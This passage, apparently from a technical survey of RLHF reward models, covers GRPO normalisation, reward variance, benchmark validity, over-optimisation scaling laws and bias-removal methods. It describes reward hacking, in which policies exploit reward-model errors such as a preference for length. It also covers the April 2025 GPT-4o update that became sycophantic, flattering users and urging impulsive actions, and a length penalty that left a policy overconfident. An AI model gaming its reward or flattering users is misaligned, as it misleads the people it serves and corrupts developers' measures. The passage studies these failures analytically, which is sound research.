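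Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, found a case without a learned reward model. They trained language models to recommend films, books and music, using Reddit threads in which several people had answered the same request. One possible reward for a recommended title is the share of those people who also named it. Suppose 40 people answered and the policy writes eight lists. If only one list has a matching title at a given position, and only one person named it, the rewards are 1/40 and seven zeros. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, the advantages are 2.47 for the matching list and −0.35 for the rest, the same as if all 40 people had named the title.

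Rewards of 0 or 1 do not allow this. In a group of eight with at least one success and one failure, the standard deviation is always between 0.35 and 0.53, so the effect of dividing by it varies by at most a factor of 1.51 between such groups. The standard deviation of scores from a scalar reward model has no such lower limit.

In one run with the fractional reward, a three-billion-parameter Llama model diverged, and its KL divergence from the starting model rose from 0.6 to 47 after about 850 steps. But a two-billion-parameter Qwen model, trained with an added control on the length of its lists, learned normally and did as well with the fractional reward as with a reward of 1 for any title that at least one person had named. The researchers conclude that the 40-fold amplification is a worst case, not a typical outcome. The small differences between their rewards also came from real votes,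 so they are more trustworthy than small differences between a reward model's scores.

### What each remedy gives up

The table shows the advantages under four methods for a batch containing only the two groups from the four-score example. The last row assumes a judge comparing the responses in pairs ranks them in the same order as the scores.

| Method | Scores 2.00, 2.01, 2.02, 2.03 | Scores 0, 1, 2, 3 |
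|---|---|---|
| Divide by the group's standard deviation | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |
| No division | −0.015, −0.005, 0.005, 0.015 | −1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 |
| Divide by the batch's standard deviation | −0.019, −0.006, 0.006, 0.019 | −1.90, −0.63, 0.63, 1.90 |
| Win rates, divided by the group's standard deviation | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |

Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so small score differences stay small. But prompts with widely spread scores then dominate training, which is a problem when a large gap is an error. In the Wimbledon example, Skywork's reward model gave two equally correct names scores of −8.2 and −1.7. If these two answers formed a group, their advantages would be −3.25 and 3.25 without the division, and −1 and 1 with it.

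Without division by the standard deviation, the policy also learns very slowly from a prompt whose scores barely differ, even if the differences are real. *Plan-R1* (2025), a paper on planning routes for vehicles, describes another drawback of removing the division. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, their standard deviation is at most 0.5, so dividing by it at least doubles every advantage. If developers remove this step without adjusting the KL penalty, the penalty may outweigh the reward. *Plan-R1* compensates by dividing by a fixed constant instead.

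Dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch keeps the overall size of the advantages stable and preserves their proportions. But it makes prompts affect each other, since a few with extreme scores shrink the advantages of all the rest. It also loses the extra weight that division within the group gives to small but real differences. That weight was useful in the recommendation experiments. With division by the group's standard deviation, the two-billion-parameter model's top 20 titles included 22.5% of the titles people had named, compared with 22.0% with division by the batch's. These figures are for the fractional reward, where one might have expected division within the group to do the most damage.

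Pref-GRPO replaces scores with win rates. A separate model compares every pair of images in a group, and each image's reward is the share of its comparisons it wins. Wang and colleagues argue that win rates help because they are more spread out than scores. But their method still divides by the group's standard deviation, which cancels any gain from a wider spread. If the comparisons produce a consistent ranking of four images, the win rates are always 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and the advantages are the same as before.

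Win rates therefore cannot show that four images are almost equally good. But they prevent one extreme score from dominating a group, and a model given both images may rank close pairs more accurately. Wang and colleagues report a gain of 5.84% on a benchmark they built, and less of the visible deterioration. These improvements seem more likely to come from better rankings, since the updates are no smaller. However, the number of comparisons grows with the square of the group's size.

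Another option is to give less weight to groups that are likely to be misleading. Shen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Think-Answer Mismatch in LLM Reasoning Through Noise-Aware Advantage Reweighting*, do this for rewards of 0 or 1, assuming that each reward is wrong with a fixed probability p. They estimate the true success rate t from the observed rate r̄ and multiply the group's advantages by

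w = (1 − 2p) × √(t(1 − t) / (r̄(1 − r̄))), where t = (r̄ − p) / (1 − 2p)

This weight minimises the expected squared difference between the advantages GRPO uses and those it would compute from error-free rewards. With eight responses and p = 0.15, a group with four successes gets a weight of 0.7 and a group with two gets 0.57. A group with one success gets zero, because errors alone could easily have produced that success.

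When the researchers flipped 20% of the rewards at random, standard GRPO learned nothing useful in 100 steps, while their version kept improving. Without added noise, their version raised a small Qwen model's average on four mathematics benchmarks to 49.7%, compared with 46.3% for GRPO and 47.3% for Dr. GRPO. But it discards the rare successes on hard problems, which may be the most valuable examples if they are genuine. It also requires a good estimate of p.

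The same calculation works for continuous scores under the signal-plus-noise model. The best weight is √(1 − τ²/σ²), where σ is the standard deviation of the group's scores. It falls to zero when the scores vary no more than they would from errors alone. Using this weight would require an estimate of τ for each kind of prompt. A consistent bias, such as a preference for length, would also count as signal because it widens the spread of the scores just as real quality does.

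*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) changes the reward model instead. A small part of the reward model keeps training alongside the policy, with an objective that includes a group reward entropy loss. This loss standardises the scores in a group, converts them into probabilities that add up to one, and penalises the reward model if those probabilities are too even. It is meant to widen the gaps between the responses' scores so that the policy reinforces the slightly better responses and does not act on noise.

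There are reasons to doubt that it works this way. The loss standardises the scores first, so doubling every gap leaves it unchanged, and GRPO would cancel such a change anyway when it divides by the group's standard deviation. The loss can only alter the pattern of the scores, favouring groups in which one response scores well apart from the rest. Huang and colleagues argue that random errors cancel out over many groups, but a consistent bias would not. The method also updates the reward model during training, using labels taken from that model's own highest and lowest scores, so an existing bias could reinforce itself.

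In their test with a Llama model, removing the entropy loss lowered the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 34.5% to 32.3%. The baseline without any of their changes reached 28.4%, so most of the improvement came from other parts of the method. These runs used RLOO, which compares each response's score with the average score of the others but, unlike GRPO, does not divide by the standard deviation. The entropy loss may be useful, but this test does not show that it protects GRPO from amplified noise.

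## Why an accurate reward model can still train a policy slowly

A reward model can rank every response correctly and still train a policy very slowly if its scores for good and bad responses barely differ. Small differences in score produce small updates unless the training method rescales the scores, as GRPO does. Accuracy doesn't reveal this problem because it only counts correctly ordered pairs. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides the main analysis.

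### Order and spread

Reward variance measures how widely a reward model's scores spread over the responses that a given policy is likely to write:

reward variance = average of (r(x, y) − r̄(x))²

The average is over responses y sampled from the policy for prompt x, and r̄(x) is their mean score. Suppose a policy is equally likely to write any of four responses, and two reward models score them, from the worst response to the best.

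| Reward model | Scores | Accuracy | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.00, 2.01, 2.02, 2.03 | 100% | 0.000125 |
| B | 0, 2, 1, 3 | 83% | 1.25 |

Model B swaps the two middle responses, but its reward variance is 10,000 times as large.

Reward variance also depends on the policy. If one response scores 10 points above all the others, which are tied, the variance is 25 for a policy that writes it half the time and 0.0001 for a policy that writes it once in a million attempts. Doubling every score also quadruples the variance, so a fair comparison of variance between reward models requires putting their scores on a common scale.

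### Three theorems about training time

Razin and colleagues first prove a minimum for the time t that a policy needs to raise its average reward on a prompt by a fixed amount:

t ≥ C × V^(−1/3)

V is the starting policy's reward variance, averaged over the training prompts. C depends on the size of the gain, the KL penalty, the maximum response length and how sensitive the network's outputs are to changes in its weights. Cutting V by a factor of 1,000 makes the minimum time ten times as long. The bound also applies to gains in the reference reward, a more trusted measure used to check the result.

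Even with an accurate reward model, a policy can learn slowly if its responses get similar scores. The policy gradient averages each response's advantage times the gradient of its log-probability, so when all the scores are close to their mean, the advantages and the gradient are close to zero. Low score variance also provably keeps the higher derivatives small, which prevents the gradient from growing quickly.

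Another theorem shows that a perfectly accurate reward model can train a policy arbitrarily more slowly than a very inaccurate one. Razin and colleagues' accurate model ranks every response correctly, but its scores all lie within a tiny interval. Their inaccurate model gives a score of 1 to one good response, y*, and scores near zero to all the others, mostly in the wrong order. With 1,000 possible responses, its accuracy can be as low as 0.2%. The reference reward still rises within a time of order 1/π₀(y*), where π₀(y*) is the starting probability of y*, because the policy moves towards y*, which is a good response.

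The remaining theorem shows that the best reward model depends on the starting policy. For example, two reward models might each give a high score to a different good response and the same low score to everything else. A policy that often writes one of these responses and almost never writes the other will improve quickly with the reward model that favours its usual response. It will improve slowly with the other reward model, because nearly everything it writes gets the same score.

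All three proofs assume exact gradients and very small steps, whereas real training estimates the gradient from a few sampled responses. The two comparisons between reward models also assume a tabular policy, which has a separate parameter for every possible response. The minimum time in the first theorem doesn't need this assumption. In a tabular policy, making one response more likely doesn't make similar ones more likely. That weakens the guarantee of fast progress, because any particular response of several hundred tokens starts with a tiny probability, which makes 1/π₀(y*) enormous. Real policies improve much sooner because they generalise between responses.

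### The experiment with Pythia

Razin and colleagues tested the theory on Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, with prompts from UltraFeedback. They used ArmoRM in place of human raters, both to provide the reference reward and to label the preference pairs for training five new reward models. These models differed in how many of their training prompts had on-policy pairs, meaning responses sampled from the starting policy. The other prompts kept UltraFeedback's own responses, which came from other models. The researchers also included a version of ArmoRM with its scores shrunk by a factor of 1,000 on half of the prompts, without changing any ranking.

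| Reward model | Reward variance | On-policy accuracy | Off-policy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Compressed ArmoRM | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

They trained the policy with RLOO, which does not divide by the standard deviation of the rewards. After one epoch, the gain in reference reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with on-policy accuracy. Training was much slower with compressed ArmoRM than with the less accurate models. In the first couple of epochs, one of the new reward models raised the reference reward faster than ArmoRM's own scores did, although ArmoRM defined the reference.

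That lead did not last with longer training. With the less accurate models, the reference reward levelled off sooner, and it could fall as the policy began to exploit their errors. With the accurate models, the policy also moved less from its starting point for the same gain. Low variance slows training, and low accuracy limits how much the policy can eventually gain. Speed matters in practice because RLHF runs often last only a few epochs.

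The negative correlation with accuracy is easy to misread because the contrast with variance comes largely from one reward model, compressed ArmoRM, which the researchers designed to be accurate and slow. The five new reward models rank in the same order on variance and on-policy accuracy, so we can't tell from them which of the two matters. When the researchers repeated the experiment with a smaller Pythia model, different fine-tuning data or a different reference reward, the correlation with variance was only 0.26 to 0.41, and the correlation with on-policy accuracy was slightly positive. The average of variance and accuracy was a better predictor in every version, with correlations from 0.29 to 0.94. Each of these correlations was calculated from just six reward models.

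The variances also depend on how the scores are scaled. Razin and colleagues divided each model's scores by their standard deviation across all prompts, so ArmoRM's variance of 0.256 means that only about a quarter of the spread in its scores is between responses to the same prompt. The rest is between prompts. The Bradley-Terry loss leaves those differences arbitrary, and the policy can't use them. In one repeat of the experiment, the researchers gave every reward model the same average variance within prompts, which makes the theorem's minimum time about equal for all of them. The correlation between the original variances and the gain fell from 0.41 to 0.28, but with six models that drop could easily be chance.

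A separate experiment with four public reward models supports the claim that the best reward model depends on the policy. For a Llama-3.2-1B policy fine-tuned on UltraFeedback, training with a reward model that scored 74.5 on RewardBench raised the reference reward by 0.32, compared with 0.28 for one that scored 90.9. For the instruction-tuned version of the same model, the order reversed, with gains of 0.10 and 0.12. The reward model with the highest variance was also the least accurate. On both policies, it produced the largest rise in its own score but below-average gains in reference reward.

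### Benchmark scores and trained policies

Benchmarks measure off-policy accuracy, because their responses come from models other than the policy being trained. Of the five reward models in the Pythia experiment, the one trained without on-policy pairs had the highest off-policy accuracy and the lowest on-policy accuracy. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, notes more generally that accuracy on held-out pairs is weak evidence of accuracy on the responses that optimization will favor. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found a negative correlation between top models' RewardBench scores and the quality of the policies trained on them.

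Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, compared their benchmark with two uses of a reward model, one of which was best-of-N sampling. In best-of-N, the reward model picks the highest-scoring of several finished responses, and the policy is not trained. Across 113 reward models, the benchmark score had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the response picked from 16. This fits a proof by Razin and colleagues that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-N, which uses only the order of the scores.

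The other use was PPO, with 17 reward models and Tulu 3 8B SFT as the starting policy, which averaged 54.1 on nine tasks before training.

| Reward models | RewardBench 2 score | Policy's average after PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Nine built on Tulu models, with matching training prompts | 49.8 to 68.7 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| Three weaker ones of the same kind | 6.1 to 42.0 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
| Two built on Tulu, with different training prompts | 65.6 to 66.7 | 57.0 to 58.5 |
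| Three built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4 to 72.9 | 54.5 to 56.4 |

The benchmark scores distinguished bad reward models from decent ones but could not rank the decent ones. Of the nine reward models in the first row, one that scored only 55.6 produced the best policy. The plateau near 60 may be partly due to limits of the policy and the tasks, since direct preference optimization reached 60.3 with the same preference data.

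The Llama-based results are harder to dismiss. The reward model with the highest benchmark score, 72.9, gave the best result of all 17 in best-of-16 sampling but raised the policy's average by only 0.4 points with PPO. Lowering the KL penalty did not fix this. Malik and colleagues attribute the small gain to the mismatch between the policy and the model the reward model was built on. They didn't report reward variance for these runs, so the cause could be low variance, more errors on Tulu's responses, or both. They advise copying the recipe behind a high-scoring reward model and applying it to one's own policy, instead of using the finished model.

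In a larger test, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, trained four small language models with 13 reward models each. The correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the gain in reference reward stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative, even when they measured accuracy on prompts from the policy's training set. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 was a much worse predictor of that gain.

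They also give a reason other than variance. Suppose the best response has a probability of 1% and a reward of 1, a mediocre one has a probability of 30% and a reward of 0.8, and many bad responses share the remaining probability with rewards of −1. The average reward is −0.44. In their simplified setting, each response's logit (the number that softmax turns into a probability) grows at a rate equal to the response's probability times its advantage, which is its reward minus the average. That rate is 0.01 × 1.44 = 0.014 for the best response and 0.30 × 1.24 = 0.37 for the mediocre one, so the policy concentrates on the mediocre response and can stay there for a very long time.

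If a reward model wrongly gives the mediocre response a reward of −1, only the best response has a positive advantage, and the policy moves directly towards it. The error makes the reward model less accurate and lowers the initial reward variance from 0.70 to 0.04, but the policy reaches the best response much sooner. High reward variance therefore does not guarantee fast progress.

Shang and colleagues used this analysis to adjust the accuracy measure. Their version does not penalize a wrong ranking if the overrated response still scores below the policy's average, because training will usually make that response less likely anyway. The adjusted measure usually predicted the gains better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlations with them also stayed below 0.4.

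A benchmark can predict policy performance better when it closely matches the intended use. For *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) built pairs of good responses in which only one meets a particular user's stated needs. They report that scores on these pairs track best-of-N and PPO results more closely than earlier personalisation benchmarks do. Some of that agreement is expected, because they judged the resulting policies against the same kind of personal criteria. Benchmark scores can also mislead for generative reward models. *R-Align* (2026) describes two with similar scores, one of which improved the policy while the other made it collapse.

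### What changes with GRPO

Compressed ArmoRM's only fault was that its scores were too close together on half of the prompts. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group's scores, so under GRPO compressed ArmoRM should train a policy nearly as fast as ArmoRM itself. Razin and colleagues did not test this. Their GRPO runs used the public reward models, and the best one again varied with the policy. If those runs sampled two responses per prompt, as the RLOO runs did, dividing by the standard deviation left only the sign of each score difference. Differences in variance could then hardly explain why the best model varied, and the explanation would have to be mainly which pairs each model ranked wrongly.

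The division enlarges noise along with real differences, and the policy is still drawn to mediocre responses. Shang and colleagues used the division to train Qwen3-1.7B on prompts with two constraints that a program could check. When one constraint was much easier than the other, the policy could learn only the easy one if each earned half credit, but it could learn both if it was rewarded only for meeting both.

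Multiplying all the scores by a constant has the same problem with noise, and it did not change the overall pattern in preliminary experiments by Razin and colleagues. They suggest training reward models to produce larger margins instead. *MMR1* (2025) keeps the scores unchanged and selects prompts whose responses receive varied rewards, based on a theorem that guarantees more improvement where variance is higher. With a scalar reward model, this method could also select prompts whose scores vary only because of noise.

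*ReDit* (2025) adds random noise to rewards that take only a few values, such as 0 and 1, and reports faster training and better results. The theorems about reward variance do not explain that gain, because zero-mean noise that is independent of the responses leaves the expected gradient unchanged before any rescaling. The benefit must come from something else, such as more varied exploration.

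## How a policy exploits the score, and why fixing one bias can create another

Training a policy on a reward model's scores makes high-scoring responses more likely, including those that score highly only because the reward model overrates them. As these overrated responses become common, the policy's output moves away from the responses in the original preference pairs, and the reward model must score kinds of text that its training barely covered. The score can then keep rising while response quality stalls or falls. Researchers call this over-optimisation. It is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

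### Why quality can fall while the score rises

Random errors explain why a policy improves less than its scores suggest. Suppose each score is the response's true quality plus an independent error, and that quality and error are both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Quality then accounts for half the variance in the scores, so on average a response that scores 4 points above the mean is only 2 points better, and one that scores 6 points above it is 3 points better. Average quality therefore still rises with the score, but only half as fast.

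Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, point out that errors of this kind can never make quality fall. They mainly blame the fall on patterns that hold in the training data but not outside it. If labellers nearly always preferred 200 words to 50 but never compared 200 with 2,000, the reward model learned to add points for length but not where to stop. Gao and colleagues report seeing policies trained this way write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

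### The curve for reinforcement learning

Tracking quality throughout training would take a huge number of human labels, so Gao and colleagues replaced the labellers with a large reward model. They took the six-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT and treated its score as the truth. This was their reference reward. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they used 90,000 of these to train smaller reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then used PPO, without a KL penalty, to train a policy against each small model, and recorded how the reference reward changed. The results fitted the curve

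R(d) = d (α − β log d)

where R is the gain in reference reward and d is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and its starting point. α and β are fitted constants, and this β has nothing to do with the weight of the KL penalty.

With α = 1 and β = 0.4, the gain is 1 at d = 1, peaks at 1.79 at d = 4.5, and returns to zero at d = 12.2. The peak is always at d = exp(α/β − 1), and the gain returns to zero at about 2.7 times that value. Lowering β to 0.3 raises the peak to 3.09 and moves it to d = 10.3. In the experiments, larger reward models had a smaller β and about the same α, so the policy could train for longer against them and gain more before quality fell.

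More preference data also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger policy did not over-optimise faster. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence, although Gao and colleagues compared only those two sizes. They also warned that their policies were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and that the curve might not hold for policies that could.

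For best-of-n sampling, Gao and colleagues fitted the curve R(d) = d(α − βd). They chose this formula using data with up to 1,000 responses per prompt, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000, which is better evidence for the formula than a good fit to existing data.

### What later work confirmed and revised

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's verdicts on the policy's responses as the reference and found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits direct preference optimization and similar methods, which use no separate reward model. Dropping the reward model therefore does not prevent over-optimisation. Correcting for length didn't prevent it either, and may have made it worse.

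Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for how the gain depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one. They assume that the true rewards of possible responses are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. If a developer has M comparisons and allows a KL divergence of K, then

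gain ≤ σ √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The KL divergence limits how strongly the policy can favour its best responses, which explains why the gain at first grows with the square root of K. The data sets a separate limit. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, so the policy can do no better than pick the best relevant response among them, and the expected maximum of many normal draws grows very slowly with their number. With p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises this ceiling by only 37%.

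To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the reference and trained much smaller ones on its labels rather than on human labels. They picked the best of up to 8,192 sampled responses, or reweighted the samples by their scores, instead of training a policy. The best gain at each amount of data closely followed the square root of log M, although for the smallest reward model log M itself fitted about as well.

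Their theory explains the rise and the ceiling, but not the fall. Its proof assumes that the reward model gives the best estimate of each response's reward that the data allows. The expected score then always equals the expected true reward, so a policy cannot raise one while lowering the other. The fall that Gao and colleagues measured must come from reward models that estimate reward less well from their data, for instance by extrapolating a preference for longer responses too far.

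### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case in a deployed product is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later.

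OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals with different weights. This update added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that ChatGPT users give to responses. OpenAI said the signal was often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but conceded that such ratings can favour agreeable responses. Its early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In a shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

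This example does not cleanly show a policy exploiting one faulty scalar reward model, because OpenAI did not describe the models behind its reward signals or test the effect of the thumbs ratings alone. A reward model trained on those ratings might even have predicted them well, in which case the problem would be that people sometimes give a thumbs-up to flattery. The experiments by Gao and colleagues exclude such errors because their reference reward is correct by definition.

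The company's tests missed the problem. Its evaluations on fixed datasets generally looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. A small number of users tried the new model and seemed to like it, but OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so the trial shared a weakness with the new reward. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway, and later called this the wrong decision.

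OpenAI also reported that each of the changes had looked beneficial individually. A change to the reward can do well when tested alone and still do harm, because its effect depends on what else the reward contains.

### Why removing one bias can strengthen another

Most methods for repairing a reward model remove one bias at a time, such as a preference for longer responses. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) argues that a policy trained on the repaired scores may exploit a different feature correlated with the first.

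Suppose a reward model adds a = 1 point for each standard deviation of length and b = 0.5 points for each standard deviation of stated confidence. In the starting policy's responses, the two features have a correlation of ρ = −0.5, because caveats take up words. If both are normally distributed, the optimal policy under a KL penalty with weight β shifts their averages by

length: (a + ρb) / β

confidence: (b + ρa) / β

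With β = 1, average length rises by 0.75 standard deviations and average confidence doesn't change. The credit for confidence raises average confidence by 0.5, but the credit for length lowers it by the same amount because it favours longer responses with more caveats.

Now the developer removes the credit for length, so that a = 0. Average length falls to 0.25 below its starting level, and average confidence rises by 0.5. The reward model gives confidence as much credit as before, but the preference for length no longer offsets it. A developer who checked only length would conclude that the repair had worked.

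### Why a fixed test set cannot settle the matter

Whether the repair helps depends on how it changes the qualities people care about. Suppose the reward model also adds 1 point for each standard deviation of factual accuracy, and that only accuracy matters. If length and accuracy have a correlation of s in the starting policy's responses, removing the credit for length changes average accuracy by −sa/β. The table shows the effect of the same repair on four starting policies, with the same reward model and β = 1.

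| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with accuracy | Change in confidence | Change in accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.3 | 0 | +0.3 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.3 | +0.5 | +0.3 | Success with a side effect |
| −0.5 | +0.3 | +0.5 | −0.3 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | +0.3 | 0 | −0.3 | Overcorrection |

A benchmark of fixed responses gives the same result in all four rows because the reward model, the repair and the benchmark are the same in each. Knowing the true quality of every benchmark response wouldn't help, because the outcome depends on how the features occur together in the policy's own responses, which the benchmark does not contain. Lamparth and colleagues use a construction of this kind to prove that no score calculated from a fixed test set can always distinguish these four outcomes.

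The theorem shows that such cases exist but doesn't show that they are common, so a benchmark may still be a useful guide in practice. There is also an exception when the test responses come from the starting policy. Because the optimal policy only reweights the starting policy's responses, someone who knew the true quality of enough of them could calculate the outcome without training. Aouad and colleagues used this kind of reweighting in their experiments. But when β is small, a handful of high-scoring responses dominate the calculation, and developers don't know the true quality of each response.

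Removing a feature usually changes the spread of the scores, which accuracy benchmarks also miss. The spread matters because halving every score has the same effect on the optimal policy as doubling the weight of the KL penalty.

### A length penalty that made a policy overconfident

Lamparth and colleagues looked for substitution in real training. They used GRPO to train Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on prompts from UltraFeedback, with scores from the Llama-based Skywork-Reward-V2 model. From each score they subtracted a penalty:

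reward = score − λ × (number of tokens) / 100

They trained for 600 steps with λ = 0, 4 and 8, using four random seeds for each value. The table shows how the averages changed from λ = 0 (no penalty) to λ = 8 (the strongest penalty).

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Response length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Stated confidence, from 0 to 1 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones | 0.72 | 0.65 |
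| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 56% | 41% |

The third measure is the chance that the policy states higher confidence in a correct answer than in a wrong one, so 0.5 would mean that its stated confidence does not help distinguish them. Accuracy did not change on MMLU, a multiple-choice test. On TriviaQA, where the policy has to write out the answer to a factual question, it became less accurate and more confident.

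Reduced hedging is a plausible explanation. Caveats add tokens, and earlier tests had shown that this reward model scores hedged answers lower than direct ones, so dropping a caveat both reduces the penalty and tends to raise the reward model's score. But the experiment doesn't show that overconfidence caused the loss of accuracy. Confidence rose by only 0.04 while accuracy fell by 15 percentage points, and the penalty may have reduced accuracy more directly by discouraging the policy from working through a question before answering. In that case, the loss of accuracy would be closer to overcorrection, and the rise in confidence would be a separate side effect. The result also comes from only one small policy and one reward model.

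The runs without a penalty count in favour of scalar reward models, because they are evidence against the view that any policy trained on a scalar score will deteriorate. After 600 steps of training on the score alone, the policy's confidence and its accuracy on TriviaQA were still at their starting levels. The damage came from the penalty, which was meant as a repair. The runs without it don't show that training on the score made the policy more accurate, or that it would stay harmless beyond 600 steps.

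Penalizing one feature does not always make the policy exploit a correlated one. In the GRPO experiment, the length penalty caused no statistically significant change in how often the policy gave in to users. Lamparth and colleagues also examined 14,375 responses from eight language models to people who had described a personal conflict on Reddit, where other users had judged them to be in the wrong. Responses that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, which is why a length penalty might have encouraged sycophancy.

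### Thirty published repairs

Lamparth and colleagues also re-tested a published length regression, which cut the average strength of the correlation between length and score from 0.316 to 0.037 across five reward models with all prompts pooled. But a policy learns from differences between responses to the same prompt, and the method did much worse when responses were compared within each prompt. On AlpacaEval prompts, all four of the newer reward models ended up favouring shorter responses, and for three of them the correlation was stronger than before the regression. On mathematics problems, all four favoured longer responses more than before. The projection method of Fein and colleagues, which removes a bias direction from the reward model's internal state, did better, improving results for four of the five reward models.

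The researchers then surveyed 30 published methods for reducing bias in preference learning. Five of them lowered the true reward, or the best available measure of it, in at least one setting. Another 12 improved results when their developers tested the policy's own responses, but the developers did not report the effect on a stated list of other features. The papers on the remaining 13 included no measurement of whether the policy improved. None of the 30 papers measured the resulting policy's confidence.

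The survey shows that developers have rarely looked for substitution, so nobody knows how common it is. These gaps don't mean that the methods failed. The survey applies a standard that did not exist when most of the work appeared, and the twelve methods that improved results may be good enough even if some other feature shifted.

### Measuring several features on the policy's own responses

The proposed test compares two policies, one trained on the original reward model and one on the repaired version. For each policy, the developer measures true quality and the average value of several features, which must include at least length, confidence and sycophancy. Lamparth and colleagues prove that these measurements are enough to identify the outcome. The proof is short because they define the outcomes by the same quantities, so the theorem mainly specifies what a developer needs to measure.

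They also recommend testing at least two starting policies from different model families, since the same repair can help one and harm another. If quality falls, the developer should repeat the comparison while removing only part of the credit for the feature. If removing half the credit improves quality, the original correction was too strong. If removing any amount fails to help, the feature was probably carrying useful information.

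The test would have caught the problem in the GRPO experiment, where length and MMLU accuracy alone looked fine. But it covers only the features on the developer's list, and averages can hide changes that cancel out, as when a policy becomes more confident on some topics and less on others. The test also needs a reliable measure of quality, which is hard to get for the open-ended tasks that lead developers to use reward models, and a judge with the same biases as the reward model would approve the wrong policy.

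Lamparth and colleagues allow best-of-N sampling as a substitute for training to save computing time. This is a weaker check, because the RewardBench 2 experiments showed that a reward model that does well in best-of-N sampling can still fail in PPO. Gao and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning moves the policy much further from its starting point than best-of-N sampling does, so training may expose errors that sampling would miss.

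### Ensembles, bounded rewards and KL penalties

Some defences do not require the developer to know which feature the policy will exploit. An ensemble scores each response with several reward models and averages the results, or subtracts a penalty when they disagree. If m models have errors with variance τ² and the correlation between any two models' errors is c, the variance of the average error is

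τ² × (c + (1 − c) / m)

With c = 0.5, five models reduce the variance to 60% of its original value, and no number of models can reduce it below 50%. If the models all overrate long answers, they will agree, and a penalty for disagreement won't apply. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models built from the same pretrained model share errors, and they state in their subtitle that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Duan and colleagues add that training and running several large models is expensive.

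A KL penalty limits good changes as well as bad ones. In the confidence example, doubling β halves the unwanted rise in confidence, from 0.5 to 0.25, but it also halves the policy's gain in accuracy from the credit for accuracy. When Gao and colleagues added a KL penalty to their PPO runs, the reference reward at any given KL divergence stayed the same. The penalty had the same effect as stopping training early, though they cautioned that this might depend on their settings. Stopping early helps if it happens before quality peaks, but a developer who sees only the score can't tell where the peak is.

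A KL penalty is also weak against rare, enormous reward errors. Suppose the starting policy writes a certain meaningless response once in a million attempts, and the reward model overrates it by 1,000 points. Raising the response's probability to 1% increases the average score by about 10 points. The KL divergence is only 0.08, so at β = 0.1 the penalty is less than 0.01. Lamparth and colleagues cite Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, who showed that KL penalties fail when very large errors are common enough relative to their size.

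Bounding the reward addresses this case. If a developer passes every score through a sigmoid, so that it lies between 0 and 1, the same change in the policy can raise the average reward by at most 0.01, barely more than the penalty. The policy then gains much less from one absurd score, but the order of the responses stays the same, so a wrong answer that outranked a right one still does. The sigmoid also squeezes high scores together, which slows learning from good responses, though GRPO's rescaling would largely undo this. A bound doesn't prevent substitution either, since the theorem of Lamparth and colleagues already assumes bounded rewards.

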